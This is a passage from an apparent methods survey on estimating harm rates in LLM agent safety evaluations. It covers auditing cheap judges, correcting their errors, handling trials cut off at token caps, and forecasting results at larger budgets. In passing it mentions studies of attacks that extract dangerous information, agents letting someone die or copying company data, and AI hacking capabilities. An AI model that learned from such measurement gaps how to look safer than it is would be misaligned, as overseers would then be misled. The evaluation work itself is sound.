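The evaluator can review suspicious transcripts more often than others, as long as every transcript has a known, nonzero chance of review. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts. Experts review 50 of the flagged transcripts and find harm in 40, then review 45 of the 900 unflagged ones and find harm in two. Each reviewed transcript represents two transcripts in the flagged group and 20 in the unflagged group, so the estimate is 40 × 2 + 2 × 20 = 120 harmful transcripts, or 12%. This estimate is sensitive to the small unflagged sample, since one more harmful transcript among those 45 would have raised it by two percentage points.

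Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, tested a general form of this method. For each trial, it computes:

predicted result + (true result − predicted result) ÷ chance of review

The second part applies only to trials that a human reviewed. Averaging these values gives an unbiased estimate even when the predictions are poor, because the reviewed trials correct them. On a partly simulated benchmark of four agents, this audit kept the bias below 0.3 percentage points for every agent, and its 95% intervals contained the true rate about 94–95% of the time. Choosing transcripts to review based on their uncertainty reduced the average error only slightly, from 2.3 to 2.1 points.

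Ordinary confidence intervals become unreliable if auditors keep running trials until the interval looks decisive. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 trials each and recalculated the interval after every trial. The ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval designed for repeated checks, did so in 99.5%.

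These results come from simulations, and the team has not yet run the method on real agents with live judges. No published agent safety evaluation appears to have used a paired audit to correct its main harm rate. Jia and colleagues collected the right kind of data for this when they repeated some of their scenarios with a longer limit, but they used the longer runs only as a check.

### Correcting a judge's mistakes

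When the shortcut is a cheap judge, the evaluator can correct the harm rate using two measures of the judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of harmful transcripts that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe transcripts that it passes. The judge flags some harmful transcripts correctly and some safe ones by mistake, so:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

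Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on medical screening, corrects an observed rate using the test's sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges. With an observed rate of 10%, a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.95 − 1), or about 7.7%.

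With an observed rate of 4%, the same formula gives −1.5%. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of safe transcripts should flag about 5% even if the agent does no harm. A rate of 4% means that either chance lowered the count or the specificity is wrong for these transcripts. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of invented film and product recommendations, three of four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero because the specificity was estimated from only three labelled items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero. A safety report that did the same would need to show a wide interval beside the zero, or readers could mistake a failed correction for evidence of no harm.

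When harm is rare, a judge must almost never flag safe trials. Suppose an agent causes harm in 0.1% of 100,000 trials. The judge above would correctly flag 70 of the 100 harmful trials and wrongly flag 4,995 safe ones. Its specificity would have to be about 99.93% for false alarms not to outnumber correct flags. Confirming that specificity would take roughly 4,300 safe transcripts with no false alarms.

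When harm is uncommon, labeling safe transcripts therefore reduces uncertainty more than labeling harmful ones. In the 7.7% example, an error of one percentage point in specificity moves the corrected rate by 1.4 points, compared with 0.1 points for the same error in sensitivity. If the specificity of 0.95 was estimated from 100 safe transcripts, uncertainty in that estimate alone would give the corrected rate a margin of error of about six points either way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a small pilot to decide how to divide the labels between the two groups.

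An evaluator who only needs to know whether harm exceeds a threshold can adjust the threshold instead. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this with the first formula above. If the limit is 1% true harm, the judge in the example should flag less than 0.70 × 1% + 0.05 × 99%, or 5.65%, of transcripts. But it would flag 5% of transcripts from a completely harmless agent. The evaluator needs about 7,500 transcripts to tell these two rates apart, even if they know the judge's accuracy exactly.

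The human labels can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the calibration then measures how often the judge agrees with the reviewers, not how often the judge is right. The reviewers' mistakes carry over into the corrected rate, and having the judge grade more transcripts does not remove them.

### When judge corrections fail

The correction assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every agent's transcripts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when evaluators save labelling costs by measuring a judge's accuracy once and reusing that measurement for several models. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions with known answers, so Fiedler could compare each estimate of the gap between the models with the true gap. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in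 percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Mathematics (true gap +0.3) | Biology (true gap +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| judge's raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| formula, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| formula, separate calibration | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

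In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Correcting each model separately took more resources and removed this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated the gap.

Fiedler traces the failure to the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In biology, it was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error. Fiedler recommends reporting this number for each model and weakening the claim when it is low or differs between models. That check is not sufficient, because in mathematics the two models' values did not differ significantly, yet the shared correction still produced a gap where there was almost none.

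A judge's accuracy can vary more when it grades agents, because their transcripts differ in length and content. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84–88% of successes in the shortest third of transcripts but only 18–48% in the longest third. They did not rerun this analysis, and longer transcripts may also differ in other ways. In their own partly simulated benchmark, one correction shared across agents was off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions.

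This bias is easy to calculate. Suppose two agents both cause harm in 20% of trials. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 for the first agent and 0.50 for the second, whose transcripts are longer, and a specificity of 0.95 for both. It will flag 18% of the first agent's trials and 14% of the second's. If the evaluator corrects both rates using a sensitivity of 0.70, the estimates are 20% and 13.8%, and the second agent looks safer only because its transcripts are harder to judge.

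In safety tests, a grader's miss rate can also vary by field. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which measures how easily attackers can get dangerous information out of models, compared its automatic grader with human labels on 600 responses. They agreed on 89%, but the grader missed 23.6% of the successful attacks overall, with miss rates of 33% in biology and 11.4% in computer security. If 20% of attacks really succeeded in both fields and the grader raised no false alarms, correcting both results with the overall miss rate would give about 17.5% for biology and 23% for security. Part of the labelled sample was balanced by the grader's own verdicts. Before using such a sample to estimate the miss rate, the evaluator must weight the labels by how common each verdict is in the full test.

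Changing the grader can also create an apparent difference between agents. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tested models in scenarios where an agent could let someone die or copy data out of a company. An earlier grader had overcounted killings by about a factor of two, and the factor varied between versions of the model. In one comparison, a gap of 8.3 points between two versions fell to 0.2 points when both were measured in the same session. The researchers now use one fixed grader and run compared models together where they can. This keeps some errors from looking like differences between models, but it does not remove errors that affect every model.

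A judge also needs to be recalibrated when its model or prompt changes. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared ways of grading customer-service agents and found that either change could reverse the direction of a judge's errors. Adding the company's policy to the prompt made a stronger judge stricter but no better at separating good transcripts from bad ones.

Grading errors can also change which attack looks most dangerous. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of attacks on chatbots, notes that evaluators usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its outputs. An attack that tries many outputs therefore has many chances to trigger a false alarm. In one comparison, the attack with the highest success rate had the lowest after the researchers adjusted for how often the judge's flags were right. The researchers suggest collecting several flagged outputs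 for each request. Stopping at the first one saves compute but makes the result more sensitive to the judge's mistakes.

### Trials that stop at the token cap

Counting trials as failures when they hit the token cap underestimates the success rate with a larger budget. Dropping them usually overestimates it, because trials that finish early tend to be the easy ones.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who leave a study before its end, uses trials that ran longer to estimate how the trials that were stopped early would have ended. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 trials for up to two million tokens each, and 30 succeed, 20 fail and 50 are still running at the limit. The evaluator picks ten of the 50 at random and lets them continue to ten million tokens. By then, four have succeeded, two have failed and four are still running.

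success within 10 million tokens = 30% + 50% × 4/10 = 50%

Continuing only ten trials takes at most 80 million extra tokens, compared with 400 million for all 50, but it leaves a margin of about 17 points either way. Counting every unfinished trial as a failure would have given 34%, and dropping them all would have given 61%. Treating the 22 failures as unfinished would have given between 58% and 69%, depending on when they occurred, because that means assuming that agents that had already failed would have gone on to succeed as often as the rest.

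Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, built this distinction into a model of how language models answer mathematics questions. It has one rate for correct answers and another for wrong ones, and both apply only to responses that are still running. The chance of a correct answer within t tokens is:

F(t) = sum over all token counts u up to t of [chance of still running at u × chance of finishing correctly at u]

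The team collected ten responses to each of 2,787 questions from each of ten model set-ups, fitted the statistical model on about half the questions and tested it on the rest. Its squared prediction error was 0.091, compared with 0.100 for a version that ignored both the question and the token count. Weaker models failed mostly by giving wrong answers, while most stronger models more often failed by not finishing. A token cap therefore hides more about the stronger models, which evaluators have most reason to worry about.

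Jiang and colleagues make no predictions beyond the largest budget they observed. If every trial has the same cap, survival analysis cannot estimate what would happen after it without assuming a shape for the curve. To estimate this from the data alone, an evaluator needs at least some longer trials, like the ten above. *Budget-constrained Active Learning to Effectively De-censor Survival Data* (2025) studies how to spend a limited budget on following up patients whose outcomes are unknown, which is the medical version of this problem.

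### Stopping that carries information

These methods work only if, among trials that have gone the same way so far, whether a trial is stopped is unrelated to how it would have ended. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats a step limit fixed in advance as meeting this condition, but not a trial that ends because the agent wrote a command the software couldn't read. Such a trial has failed, and counting it as unfinished would overestimate the agent's success rate.

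Stopping also gives information about a trial's likely outcome when an evaluator ends trials that look hopeless, or when an approach that uses a lot of memory crashes the machine. The repeated-answer rule in McFadyen and colleagues' study is another example, since it ends trials in which the agent is stuck. In the 100-trial example, an evaluator who continued the ten most promising trials might see eight successes and estimate 70% instead of 50%.

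Rerunning only the failures causes a related problem. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research company, measured time horizons in hacking with ten security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the best models had a 50% horizon of about three hours with two million tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, adds that rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failures with ten million tokens raised its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

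Part of that rise could come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens. An agent that solves every task half the time, whatever its budget, would go from 50% to 75% if it retried its failures. Rerunning a sample of the failures at the old budget would measure this effect. AISI found a comparable rise with a larger increase in tokens, so the extra budget probably explains much of the rise.

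Scoring only completed trials also creates a selection effect. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, a small model's average score fell when it received a larger budget, partly because weaker runs that had gone unfinished and unscored at smaller budgets were now completed. The fall disappeared when the comparison included only set-ups with at least three completed runs at every budget.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses survival methods to model the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends the episode, and treats agents that do not do so within 20 steps as censored. An evaluator could model the first harmful action the same way, with a separate category for agents that finish without doing harm.

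### Logistic models of time horizons

AISI's hacking horizons come from a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (human time ÷ h)^β]

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. AISI fits this curve to token-censored success rates, which count a success only if it came within the chosen number of tokens. Fitting it at both 2.5 million and 50 million tokens shows how much the horizon depends on the cap. But the fit at 2.5 million does not predict the additional successes that a larger budget would have produced. Predicting those would require adding a term for tokens to the model and testing its predictions on longer trials.

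The curve's shape is also an assumption. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted more flexible curves to 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. A tenfold increase in horizon from three to 30 minutes is therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though the standard logistic model treats them as equally difficult.

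It is also hard to tell from such a curve how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. The risk could appear to fall with time because easy and hard tasks are mixed together. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve with β of 1 or less is equally consistent with agents whose risk stays constant within each task. Repeated runs help separate these explanations, but only if the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one.

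In four preregistered experiments with two open models, Zhao doubled the number of steps requested in a simple task, and accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared, fell every time. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for much of the fall. The tasks were artificial, but the results give evaluators a reason not to extrapolate failure rates from short tasks to long trials.

### Forecasting large budgets from small ones

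A forecast is useful only if the evaluator knows how wrong such forecasts tend to be. Evaluators usually check this by fitting a curve to results at small budgets, predicting the result at a larger budget, and comparing the prediction with trials left out of the fit.

Suppose an agent solves 20% of tasks within one million tokens and 32% within four million, a gain of six points per doubling. If the gain stays constant, the agent will solve 44% within 16 million and about 54% within 50 million. Before reporting 54%, the evaluator extends a random sample of trials to 16 million and finds a success rate of 36%. The forecast of 44% was eight points too high after only two doublings. A forecast of no improvement beyond four million would have been only four points too low, so the evaluator has no good reason to trust the figure for 50 million.

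The evaluator should choose the curve before looking at the results from the larger budgets, and repeat the test on several models. A curve that worked for last year's agents may fail for a new agent that makes better use of long trials.

No published work appears to report forecast errors for agent safety results at larger token budgets. AISI lists estimating high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open question and is developing methods for it. The closest published errors are for forecasts across different amounts of training compute, the computation used to create a model. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times as much training compute had an average error below three percentage points. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found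 that forecasts were useful for up to about 100 times as much training compute and had larger errors beyond that.

Those errors probably understate the difficulty for agents, whose rate of improvement can change during a trial. *When Agents Slow Down* found that once agents had summarised their earlier work a few times to free up space, they improved no faster than independent attempts would. A curve fitted before the first summary could therefore overestimate later progress. A test with a very small compute budget might even end before any agent needed to summarise its work.

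Evaluators can also try to predict a trial's outcome from its first steps. *EarlyEval* trained a predictor on more than 21,000 transcripts of other agents and stopped each trial once its outcome seemed clear. On one benchmark with 16 agents, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.991 with the ranking from full runs, and only three agents moved, by one place each. However, the benchmark tests ability rather than safety, and the predictions depend on how earlier agents behaved. A new agent that can recover from a bad start could be predicted to fail and have its trial stopped before it recovers.

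### Testing several shortcuts at once

Adding up the separate biases of two shortcuts can give the wrong total. A factorial design measures every combination. Suppose an evaluator wants to save money with a shorter token limit and a cheaper judge, and finds these harm rates:

| | Costly judge | Cheap judge |
|---|---|---|
| Long limit | 24% | 18% |
| Short limit | 14% | 12% |

The short limit alone lowers the rate by ten points, and the cheap judge alone lowers it by six. If these effects added up, using both would give 8%, but the measured rate is 12%. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) defines the interaction as the measured result minus this additive prediction, which is four points here. The effects may overlap because some harm occurs late in long transcripts, where the cheap judge would have missed it anyway. Correcting for each shortcut separately, by adding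 both effects back, would raise the 12% to 28%, four points above the reference.

Detecting an interaction of four percentage points would take about 2,700 trials in each of the four conditions if all the trials were independent. The evaluator can run far fewer by using one set of long trials for all four conditions. Both judges grade each transcript in full and also cut off at the short limit, so the agent doesn't have to be run again. This works only if the agent does not know its limit and the judges see nothing after the cut when they grade the shortened transcripts.

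Estimating the bias from simulated tools or a shared machine requires new trials, because these shortcuts change what the agent does. The number of combinations to test doubles with each added shortcut, from four with two shortcuts to 32 with five. An evaluator could run only some combinations, but would then have to assume that certain interactions are negligible. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) adds that evaluators can't distinguish the most complex interactions from ordinary variation between runs unless they repeat trials of the same combination.

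*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used a factorial design on safety tests, though not to measure compute savings. It analysed 60,112 results from combinations of models, scaffolds and benchmarks. The average effect of the scaffold was small. The interaction between scaffold and benchmark explained 3.2 times as much of the variation, and for one model on one benchmark the scaffold changed the safety rate by up to 47.5 points. A shortcut's average bias across many tests could similarly be a poor estimate of its bias on any one of them.

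### Bounds when no reference test is affordable

An evaluator can report lower and upper bounds without running any trials with a larger budget, as with the censored login trials. If 12% of trials show harm, 70% finish without any, and 18% reach the token cap while still harmless, the harm rate with a larger budget lies between 12% and 30%. The range is as wide as the share of missing outcomes, a result that *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces to work by the economist Charles Manski.

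Such bounds are safe but can be far too wide. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a report on joint tests by government institutes, describes a model that failed nearly all the professional-level hacking tasks and reached its token limit on about 81% of those failures. The bounds on its success rate with unlimited tokens would therefore run from near zero to about 80%, but a much larger budget hardly improved its results.

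An evaluator can narrow the range with an extra assumption, but has to justify that assumption. In the example above, assuming that unfinished trials are no more dangerous than finished ones lowers the upper bound from 30% to about 15%. This would be a poor assumption for *BLINDSPOT*, because a trial that stopped at turn four would not have reached its most dangerous part.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that limits on a judge's accuracy also give a range for the harm rate. Suppose the judge flags 10% of transcripts, and earlier studies suggest a sensitivity between 0.60 and 0.90 and a specificity between 0.93 and 0.99. The correction formula then gives a true rate between 3.6% and 15.3%. The accuracy limits have to come from outside the test, for instance from human labels on similar transcripts. If a few labels are available, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly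 Bad Judges* (2026) combines them with such limits, which makes the estimate less variable but slightly biased.

The same approach helps when the new agent produces a kind of transcript that nobody has labelled. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, such transcripts make up 20% of the total. The labelled kinds contribute 44.5 points to the success rate, so the full rate lies between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate is 52.5%. Applying the judge's accuracy on short transcripts to all transcripts gives 43.1%, which is below the possible range.

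Several low-compute methods may all make the same mistake, so agreement between them is not a substitute for bounds on the bias. *Wrong Together* (2026), a study of language models that imitate people's survey answers, separates each model's error into a part shared by all the models and a part specific to that model. Averaging across the models removes only the model-specific part, and the amount they disagree gives no information about the shared part.

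In principle, an evaluator can use three judges whose mistakes are independent to work out the true rate without human labels. But judges often share mistakes, especially when built on the same model. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, this method's average error rose from under one point to 3.4 points as the judges' mistakes became more correlated. Reviewing a random 10% of the transcripts by hand kept the error below one point at every level of correlation.
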